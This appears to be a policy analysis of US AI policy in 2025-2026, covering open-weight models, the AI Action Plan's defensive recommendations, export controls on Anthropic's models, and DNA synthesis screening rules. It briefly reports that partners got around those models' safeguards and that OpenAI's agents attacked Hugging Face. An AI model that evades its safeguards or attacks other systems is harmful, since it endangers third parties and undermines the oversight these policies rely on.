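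Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to help, have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them when Cybersecurity Dive published its report. Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander said that some operators did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission. The most successful partnership was between Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services, which found and fixed many flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for this work because the devices' software usually comes as machine code, and the contest had used readable source code.

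Operators also benefit indirectly, because their suppliers build open-source components into their equipment. But a repaired component protects a water utility only after the supplier ships the update and the utility installs it, and CISA is largely responsible for persuading utilities to install updates.

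## The US AI Action Plan of July 2025

Sixteen days before DARPA named the winners of its contest, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which endorsed both open-weight models and AI tools for cyber defense. President Trump had called for the plan in a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American AI. The plan has three pillars, covering innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Kratsios, national security adviser Marco Rubio, and AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks signed the introduction.

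### Five recommendations on open models

The section on open models takes up about a page of the first pillar. Most of its reasons for encouraging them are practical. Startups can build on an open model without depending on one company. Businesses and governments with sensitive data can run it on their own machines. Academics often need the weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The White House also wanted the leading open models to be American and "founded on American values", because open models could become global standards in parts of business and research.

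The White House wrote that the decision to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should create "a supportive environment" for open models. This position is more favorable to open models than NTIA's advice a year earlier to hold off on restrictions and watch for danger, but it is a nonbinding policy statement. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the plan from the Washington think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers observed that the plan arguably leaves room for restrictions later.

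Five recommendations follow:

1. Improve the financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics don't have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. This fell to NIST, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program at the National Science Foundation (NSF) that gives researchers computing time and data.
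2. Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through NAIRR.
3. Prepare NAIRR to run permanently.
4. Publish a new national strategy for AI research, with OSTP in the lead.
5. Have NTIA bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

Only the fifth recommendation mentions open models. The other four would help anyone who builds or studies AI, including people who keep their weights private. None of the recommendations would pay developers to release models or change a law that hinders release.

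Supporters of open models were pleased with the plan. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for them "unexpected", because some officials worried that China was benefiting from American openness. Reports that Chinese researchers had built military tools on Meta's Llama had added to that worry. Interconnects read the plan as a clear call for more investment in open models and a sign that the government was unlikely to ban Chinese ones soon.

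### The defensive recommendations

Four parts of the plan concern defenses against the misuse or failure of AI.

| Area | Recommendation | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Set up the AI-ISAC to share information on threats to AI security | DHS |
| | Issue guidance to companies on flaws and threats specific to AI | DHS |
| | Pass on AI flaws known to federal agencies to companies | None named |
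| Incident response | Include AI in the standards and equipment of response teams | NIST, including CAISI |
| | Add AI to CISA's response playbooks | None named |
| | Encourage the sharing of information on AI flaws | Defense Department, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Model evaluation | Test leading models for national security risks, together with their developers | CAISI |
| | Assess rival countries' AI for backdoors and malign influence | CAISI |
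| | Recruit leading AI researchers | None named |
| | Build national security tests and keep them up to date | None named, but CAISI takes part |
| Biosecurity | Require federally funded research institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforce this | None named |
| | Help suppliers share data on suspicious customers | OSTP |
| | Build national security tests and keep them up to date (a repeat) | None named, but CAISI takes part |

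The biosecurity recommendations are the most useful against the misuse of open models, because they act on the DNA supplier. The three recommendations on critical infrastructure address that misuse less directly. The White House acknowledged that many operators have little money and argued that AI tools could help them stay ahead of attackers, but none of the three gives operators such tools or helps pay for them. They mostly deal with weaknesses in AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. A water utility with old software and no AI would gain little from them.

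### Two policies in one document

The plan's recommendations on open models are in its first pillar, those on critical infrastructure and incident response are in the second, and those on model evaluation and biosecurity are in the third. The White House also did not connect its support for open models to the defensive measures in its reasoning. It listed no risks of open models where it encouraged them, and it did not mention open weights in any of the four defensive sections. In the biosecurity section, it attributed the danger to AI in general.

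Two passages come closer to linking open models with defenses. The introduction commits the government, as a principle for all three pillars, to preventing the misuse or theft of advanced technology and monitoring new risks. In the section on model evaluation, the White House argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks of American models probably preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. This resembles NTIA's idea of testing closed models to learn how much time remains before open ones catch up. However, NTIA wanted thresholds at which the government would act, and the Action Plan has none.

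The plan therefore contains no bargain in which the public accepts open models in return for protection, and openness continues whether or not the defenses arrive. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes something closer to an explicit bargain. AI companies that want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. A company that stopped publishing would presumably lose its antitrust protection.

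In January 2026, Kratsios summarized the AI Action Plan to the House science committee as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. His summary left out biosecurity, cyber defense and open models.

### No recommendation names a sum

The plan does not give a dollar amount for any recommendation. The "Invest in Biosecurity" section consists of a rule for grant recipients, a meeting of suppliers and officials, and a set of model tests. When the White House discussed funding, it usually pointed to money that agencies already had, as when it told the Labor Department to retrain workers with "available discretionary funding". The introduction describes the recommendations as policies that the administration itself could deliver in the near term, which excludes anything that needs a new appropriation.

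Most of the defensive recommendations are therefore unfunded directives. The lack of funding matters a great deal for a threat-sharing center or a testing program, but little for a revised CISA playbook or a screening rule whose cost would fall largely on universities and DNA suppliers.

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan was released. They dealt with ideological bias in models the government buys, exports of American AI, and permits for data centers, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for the hearing at which Kratsios testified. The orders gave those parts of the plan immediate legal force, but its support for open models and its defenses remained recommendations.

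### What open models received

The largest federal payment for open models since the plan is an NSF award to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. NSF is contributing $75 million and the AI chipmaker Nvidia $77 million. Ai2 will use the money to build open models for scientific research. Ai2's models are open source in the strict sense, not only open-weight.

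NSF's share is several times the EU's funding for OpenEuroLLM and seven and a half times the most CAISI can spend in a year, though the second comparison is between a whole project and a single year's budget. The science committee called the award "consistent with" the plan, which is a weaker claim than saying the plan produced it. Ai2 had also lobbied for such support. The Interconnects commentator co-wrote Ai2's official submission to the White House while officials were drafting the plan, which is a reason to treat his favorable reading with some caution.

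By August 2026, NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organizations, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). NSF started the pilot in 2024, so these totals include work from before the plan. NSF has since announced an operations center to run NAIRR, in line with the third recommendation, but the committee's briefing gives no budget for it. The CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law, passed the House science committee in 2024 and was reintroduced in 2025.

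Interconnects pointed out that spreading computing time across hundreds of teams lets each of them run experiments but leaves none with enough to train a strong model, and that a single large award like Ai2's does more to produce an American competitor to DeepSeek.

The market for computing power that the White House proposed does not exist yet. A startup that wants a thousand GPUs at a low price often has to commit for two or three years. In a spot market, it could buy a few weeks of computing at the current price, and in a forward market, it could fix a price today for computing it will need next year. The Wilson Center found no federal market of either kind. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements on ways to finance computing equipment, but these are private.

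The fifth recommendation is the hardest to track. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* expected NTIA to run the meetings on adoption by small businesses, which would have suited the agency after its work on the 2024 report. The Wilson Center's account mentions neither these meetings nor a new national strategy for AI research. *One Year Later*, from the government technology outlet GovCIO Media, listed the six most significant programs from the plan's first year, including the Pentagon's chatbot platform and the export program, but none specifically for open models.

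### How the Wilson Center counted

The Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, checked the status of all 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026. It judged that the administration had completed seven, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine. It could not verify progress on the other 33 from public information. By this count, the administration has made visible progress on about two-thirds of the plan, a good record for thirteen months.

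The total of 103 matches the number of bullet points in the plan. It therefore counts the repeated recommendation on national security tests twice and gives every item equal weight, whether it calls for revising a document or rebuilding a power grid.

The Wilson Center also set a fairly low bar for "completed", which only required an agency to produce a public administrative output. One of the clearest examples is the set of purchasing tools and agreements that the General Services Administration uses to help other agencies buy AI. However, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration, did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. It is unclear whether the government now buys AI any better.

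Issuing a document scores better than spending money because an agency can publish guidance or a request for comments on its own authority within months. Building something may require an appropriation from Congress, the cooperation of other agencies or the agreement of companies, and the result takes years. The Wilson Center acknowledged the imbalance and recommended that the next review count results, such as the number of workers trained. It also suggested that Congress provide lasting funding where executive action is not enough, and require regular reports on all 103 recommendations.

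Agencies announced large sums for some parts of the plan. The Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion for electricity grid upgrades, and NSF announced a $400 million network of remotely operated laboratories, up from the $100 million it had planned. The Labor Department announced about $50 million in grants for retraining. The Wilson Center reported no comparable sum for the defensive recommendations.

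The way the audit treats secrecy may make the defenses look worse than they are, since agencies often keep work on cyber threats and weapons secret. But a new rule on DNA screening would have to be public because universities would need to follow it, and the Wilson Center found none. Model evaluation did better because of CAISI's reports on Chinese models, but the Wilson Center could not tell whether any agency had used the findings.

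### Whether openness undermines control

The Institute for Security and Technology welcomed much of the plan but noted a tension within the first pillar, which aimed to protect American AI from theft, fund research on controlling it, and encourage developers to release it openly. The institute runs a task force on how AI companies could protect their models from the most capable foreign spies, but such protection does nothing for a model whose weights are already public.

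The institute was also concerned that publishing powerful models would undermine controls on chips. The plan's third pillar calls for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, so that China cannot easily train powerful models. If American companies publish such models, Chinese laboratories and the Chinese military can use them without training their own. The institute rejected the common comparison with open-source software, arguing that open software and open weights are fundamentally different.

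One way to reconcile the two aims is to protect the strongest models and publish weaker ones, as many companies do. How much tension remains depends on how far the published models lag behind. If the gap were several years, the institute's concern would probably matter little in practice. The gap is actually months, so the concern is much harder to dismiss.

Advocates of openness gave their fullest answer a year later in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of July 24. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of published weights, but argued that closed models are not safe either, because thieves can steal them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They added that one failure could do great damage if the whole economy relied on a few closed models, and that open models let many independent teams look for weaknesses and build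 safeguards. The signatories supported this with the history of open-source software, the comparison the institute had rejected, but did not explain why it holds for weights.

In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that there are real questions about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in some infrastructure, but does not think they justify treating open models as inherently dangerous. It considers government favoritism toward closed models the greater risk at present, because of the harm to innovation and liberty.

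Dario Amodei of Anthropic focused on whether defenders gain as much from a capable model as attackers do. His post on the company's website used biology as the main example of a field where they may not. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He wanted models tested before release to settle the question.

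DARPA's contest gives cybersecurity defenders more reason for hope, but biology has no equivalent of an automatic patch. The argument that openness helps defenders is therefore weakest in biology, where the White House recommended a strict screening rule that had not appeared by the Wilson Center's cutoff.

### Attempts to restrict Chinese models

Parts of the administration were already trying to restrict some open models when the White House published the plan. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, officials considered four measures in 2025:

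- The Commerce Department would put several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would cut off American access to them without a license.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models. It circulated draft rules inside the administration that summer.
- The White House would require American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for a breach.
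- The National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office would publish a warning about Chinese AI developers.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Interconnects was therefore right that a ban was unlikely in the short term, although one came closer to happening than the plan's text suggests. Some of the officials who had resisted, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, later left.

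Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House's OSTP promised to help American companies detect and stop unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The promise targets a practice rather than a type of model. Distillation is one of the few issues on which the two sides are close. The industry letter defends it as a normal technique but accepts legal action against unlawful copying, and Amodei wants the government to stop industrial-scale distillation.

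### The export control on Anthropic's models

The government's most drastic action of 2026 was against closed models. On June 12, days after Anthropic widely released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The Wilson Center reports that Anthropic's partners had found ways around the models' safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict the most advanced models. Anthropic disagreed with the government's handling of the matter.

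The government relaxed the order in stages. It first let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to around 100 American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fortune (2026) confirmed that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

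For a few days, defenders had a very capable model that the public could not use. NTIA had hoped early warning would create this kind of advantage, and the government could arrange it only because the weights were on servers Anthropic controlled.

### Open models escape the tests

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An Axios source claimed that every three to five months, the leading developers or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. An OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

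Commercial interests explain part of the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control, while Nvidia profits from every additional model that needs chips (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). OpenAI nevertheless signed the industry letter within days, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Researchers had a different interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in Biden's White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

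Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and conceded that the tests would work only if China took part. So the Wilson Center overstated his opposition, at least as of July, when it described him as an opponent who considers open models inherently unsafe.

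The administration did not impose a ban. The Decoder, citing a New York Times report, writes that the split in the industry delayed the measures and that industry officials expected nothing severe before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September. In August the White House was instead preparing a framework for voluntary government review of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exclude lower-cost open models.

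The exemption departs from the Action Plan, which recommended testing leading models without distinguishing open from closed. It suits small developers, whose models are mostly too weak to justify a review. But for powerful American open models, it removes the check before release, the only stage when a check could still change the outcome. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) had already concluded in July that the White House's approach to security had departed from the plan and was unsettling markets.

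Congress was working on a bill closer to the plan's original aims. On September 1 a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would make the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from using American open models and publish comparisons with models from rival countries. The announcement, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), mentions no funding.

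By November 2026, the administration supported American open models and was considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wanted to go further and bar federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. They also asked the government to give American developers of open models more access to computing power, as the Action Plan had recommended in July 2025.

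## Screening DNA orders

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a DNA screening policy that requires scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that use government-verified checks. The Wilson Center could not find such a rule ten weeks earlier, in August. The policy came fifteen months after President Trump's deadline and replaces the 2024 Framework, under which suppliers vouched for themselves. Scientists have until 2027 to comply, and people who buy DNA with private money are exempt.

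### How a supplier checks an order

A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company as a text file and receive the DNA by mail. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes nucleic acid synthesis screening as a security check on these orders. The company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, considers whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

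Scientists write DNA's building blocks, called nucleotides, as four letters, so software can check an order with a kind of text search. It takes a stretch of the order and looks for similar sequences in a database such as GenBank, a large collection kept by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The government's 2010 guidance used a method called best match, in which only the closest known sequence counted. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, instead had a person assess the whole list of similar sequences, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The industry's method uses more of the evidence, but it takes staff time and is harder to apply consistently because two reviewers may disagree. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) acknowledged the criticism of best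 match in 2010 but thought it would be difficult to write clear criteria for when a person should take a closer look.

Suppliers often have no reason to refuse an order for a flagged sequence, since a vaccine developer, for example, may need a gene from the target virus. The supplier therefore has to find out who is asking. Federal guidance recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, adds that everyone involved should keep records of the transfer. Investigators can use these records to trace the material if something goes wrong.

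Each supplier sees only its own orders. If one refuses a customer, the next may not know, and no supplier may notice a suspicious pattern spread across several of them. The Action Plan therefore recommended that OSTP, the White House science office, help suppliers share data on suspicious customers. Suppliers may be slow to arrange this themselves because it would reveal their customers to competitors.

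AI design tools make it harder to screen DNA orders against a list of known dangers. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can produce similar shapes, so a tool that proposes new proteins could come up with a harmful one that doesn't closely resemble anything in the database. NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect such sequences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The report also points out that a design on a computer is only a prediction until someone makes the material and tests it. Even so, the concern complicates the argument for relying on suppliers instead of restricting models, because the advances that could give more people dangerous instructions may also make the suppliers' checks less reliable.

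### From advice to a condition of funding

The 2010 HHS guidance was voluntary. The industry turned it into standards and updated them in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). HHS published a revised version of the guidance on October 13, 2023. The Federal Register (2023) notice explains that checking only double-stranded DNA no longer made sense because laboratories could easily convert RNA into DNA and back. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, had also become common. HHS (2023) wanted screening to expand over time from regulated organisms and toxins to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The revised guidance was also voluntary, according to ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

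President Biden's AI order of October 2023 let the government require screening for some buyers without a new law, by making it a condition of research funding. OSTP published the resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. It gave federal research agencies 180 days to add the requirement to their funding terms, and OSTP expected that other research funders might adopt it too. The Energy Department, for instance, sent its contracting officers a standard clause that November (DOE's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024)). Scientists had to start checking their suppliers on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

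The Framework relied heavily on suppliers to attest that they followed the rules, and the Johns Hopkins center published a list of those that had attested. Suppliers could use commercial software, free open-source software or their own, and were supposed to apply NIST's standards where they existed. NIST worked on the standards with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and sent a blind test set to the makers of screening tools to compare their results. This was useful research, but the Framework included no routine government test of whether a particular supplier would catch a dangerous order.

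Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and on May 5, nine days after the buying rule took effect, he signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. The order gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the Framework. According to the text that Rutgers quotes, the new version had to take a "commonsense approach" and encourage screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". The call for verifiable screening addressed the Framework's main weakness, its reliance on voluntary attestation. In July, the Action Plan also called for replacing voluntary attestation with enforcement.

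The order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days to cover research without federal funding. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, welcomed this but urged OSTP to approach Congress sooner and ask for clearer legal authority over DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines. The executive branch can attach conditions to its grants, but it needs a law to regulate a private company that sells to a private customer.

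### Fifteen months past the deadline

The 90 days ran out on August 3, 2025, with no new framework. On June 24, 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to OSTP head Michael Kratsios that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. Ossoff (2026) asked him to provide, by July 17, a status report, a release date and a description of any further authority OSTP needed from Congress.

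In July the Congressional Research Service also could not determine whether the administration had revised or replaced the Framework, according to Legis1. It had the same difficulty with the government's policy on high-risk pathogen research, which the order had required within 120 days. The White House released that policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

According to ChinaTalk, the delay occurred because biosecurity "largely fell off" the administration's radar until summer 2026, when the temporary controls on Anthropic's models and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made the risks of advanced AI seem less theoretical. This is a commentator's interpretation, but it fits the timing.

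Trump's order told officials to revise or replace the 2024 Framework but did not repeal it. Accounts differ on whether the Framework still applied during these fifteen months. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* says the order "countermanded" the screening requirements, and ChinaTalk writes that the administration "nixed" the Framework, but both overstate the legal effect. In September 2026, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still carried a notice that agencies "will revise or replace" the Framework, with no mention of a withdrawal.

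The Framework stayed in force after May 2025, at least for NIH grants. The strongest evidence is the guidance on the new policy that NIH published on November 13, 2026. According to a summary by Harvard Medical School, NIH told grant recipients that its earlier screening requirements "remain in effect" until the new ones fully apply.

The Framework probably had less force in practice. Universities and suppliers knew that the government intended to replace the rules, so they had little reason to invest in meeting them. It is also unclear whether other agencies applied the Framework as consistently as NIH did, or whether any agency checked what its grant recipients bought.

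### From resemblance to function

The Framework's second, stricter stage was to begin on October 13, 2026, exactly three years after HHS published its revised guidance. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) describes the change as a shift "from resemblance to function".

In the first stage, suppliers checked whether the closest known match to each stretch of 200 nucleotides came from a federally regulated organism or toxin. The answer is fairly clear because the government publishes lists of what it regulates. Suppliers could also clear a sequence that came from a regulated organism but posed no known risk, such as a gene for a basic function that many harmless microbes share.

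The second stage required suppliers to examine shorter stretches, of only 50 nucleotides, and to look for any sequence that is dangerous because of what it does, whichever organism it comes from. Screening by function fits the biology better, since many genes in a dangerous bacterium are harmless and some genes in unregulated organisms are harmful. But it is much harder to apply, because scientists don't know what every gene does, and whether a gene contributes to disease can depend on the organism it ends up in. A supplier needs either an official list of harmful functions or staff who can judge which sequences are harmful. Examining shorter stretches adds to the work, because harmless relatives of dangerous organisms are more likely to share them.

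The government had promised guidance before the deadline to make the new standard workable, but Ram reported on October 2 that it had not appeared. The November policy assigns NIST to maintain both the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. That should settle the question for suppliers once NIST finishes the work. Until then, NIH's existing requirements apply, including the move to 50 nucleotides. Suppliers who want to follow the functional standard before NIST finishes apparently have to interpret it themselves.

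### What the November 2026 policy requires

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the most detailed account of the new policy. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to go further than the White House, but its description of the policy agrees with the Congressional Research Service's shorter, more neutral one.

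Under the policy, NIST verifies screeners, which are tools or services that check sequences. To become a certified "Adherent Supplier", a supplier must run every order of at least 50 nucleotides through a verified screener, verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money, directly or through another recipient, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from these suppliers.

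| | 2024 Framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own attestation | Certification, with a screener that NIST has verified |
| Shortest stretch checked | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 13, 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Choice of screening tool | Left to the supplier | Limited to verified screeners |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on who may buy one | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized |
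| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Start | April 26, 2025 | In stages, fully by October 2027 |

A company that ships DNA can inspect every order, but a company that sells a benchtop machine normally has no say in what the owner makes with it. The new policy closes this gap by requiring the machine itself to do the check. A laboratory can use the machine offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

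NIST will also red-team both screeners and suppliers, playing the part of an attacker to see what gets through. This may be the most important change for learning whether screening works, because it could produce the first regular evidence of how many dangerous orders suppliers catch. The government would not have to publish detailed results, and there is a good argument against publishing them.

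Enforcement falls mainly on the buyer. A recipient who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so a university employee would have a financial reason to report a violation. These penalties are much more serious than any that depended on a supplier's attestation.

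These requirements do not apply yet. According to Harvard's summary of the NIH guidance, scientists must start buying their DNA and RNA from Adherent Suppliers by July 13, 2027, and their benchtop equipment by October 11, 2027. The Action Plan recommended such a rule in July 2025, so the full requirement will take effect more than two years later.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. In this respect it is a clear example of a defensive investment. The White House wrote the policy with the convergence of AI and biology in mind, but the Congressional Research Service does not connect it with open-weight models in its summary.

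### Buyers without federal money

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI quotes the White House as wanting agencies to carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability" to all orders, but there is no mechanism to ensure this. The gap matters because someone who plans to do harm is unlikely to seek federal funding.

The rule may still reach some private buyers, because a supplier that serves both universities and companies may find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and the White House acknowledged in the policy's preamble that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards.

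*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers of DNA and benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the second target applies only to suppliers that screen, an order sent to a supplier chosen at random would be screened effectively about 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker would not choose at random, so Sentinel Bio also wants it to be hard for a bad actor to tell which suppliers might let an order through. The 72 percent figure leaves out the deterrent effect of reports to the FBI, which could be considerable.

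ChinaTalk argues that American rules would reduce the risk but not eliminate it while customers can order DNA from more permissive countries. It reports that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers. It also notes that Chinese AI developers are more inclined to publish their models, which makes safeguards inside models harder to rely on there. It proposes that the American and Chinese governments discuss synthesis screening in their AI talks, since the safeguard is narrow, places little burden on AI developers and is relatively easy to verify.

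Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more optimistic about what the United States can do alone. If suppliers must screen orders to sell in the American market, foreign companies may adopt screening without a treaty. This seems plausible for large exporters that want American university customers, but the requirement gives companies with only local customers no reason to change. British screening guidance remains voluntary.

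### Who pays

Suppliers and scientists will bear most of the visible costs. Suppliers pay for software, staff to review flagged orders, and years of record-keeping. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost of screening "modest", but some companies skip screening to save money, so the cost is evidently large enough to affect competition.

Much of the cost of screening depends on how many orders a person has to review. In an invented example, a supplier receives 20,000 orders a month, its software flags one in 200, and each flagged order takes an hour to review. That is 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job. If screening shorter stretches of DNA and defining danger more broadly tripled the number of flags, the supplier would need 300 hours, or about two full-time staff. A large company would barely notice the extra work, but a small one might, especially since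 it would have to spread the fixed cost of software and record-keeping over fewer sales.

Screening adds administrative work for universities and raises the prices they pay if suppliers pass on their costs. The NIH guidance includes record-keeping and transaction requirements for the purchases it covers. Because one researcher's mistake can endanger a whole institution's funding, even a small college with a few grants needs a way to control what its laboratories buy. In *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, Gillum and Moritz warn that the recent shift from controlling organisms to controlling sequences could overburden institutions with few resources and lead to oversight that looks thorough on paper but adds little protection.

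NIST is responsible for most of the government's share of the work. It has to write the standards for screening and customer verification, verify the screeners, maintain the list and the algorithm, run the red-team tests, and standardize how suppliers report concerns. These duties are "subject to the availability of funding", according to NTI, and it is unclear whether Congress has appropriated any money specifically for them. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a program on the subject that predates the policy. But the White House issued the policy five weeks after fiscal 2027 began, probably too late for the new duties to have shaped that year's budget request. Unless Congress has funded the work elsewhere, NIST, which lost staff in 2025, is carrying out an unfunded directive.

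A shortage at NIST could delay the whole policy. After July 13, 2027, federally funded scientists may buy DNA only from qualified suppliers, and a supplier needs a verified screener to qualify. If NIST verifies the first screeners late, the agencies will have to postpone the deadline or leave scientists with too few suppliers. A postponement is fairly likely given the administration's record, with a framework fifteen months late and no sign of the promised guidance eleven days before the October change. A few million dollars for NIST might therefore do more for the policy than much larger spending by suppliers, though no official estimate of NIST's costs appears to be public.

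Data sharing on suspicious customers is the least settled part. Verified screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. If the authorities combine these reports, they could notice a customer who approaches several companies. But the Action Plan recommended an exchange between suppliers, so that one company could learn of another's refusal before shipping an order. It is unclear whether the government plans such an exchange, or who would pay to run it.

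### The June 2026 letter

In June 2026 a large group of scientists, AI developers and biotechnology executives published an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA and RNA. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* describes signatories ranging from the heads of the major AI companies to AI skeptics. They include OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to ChinaTalk.

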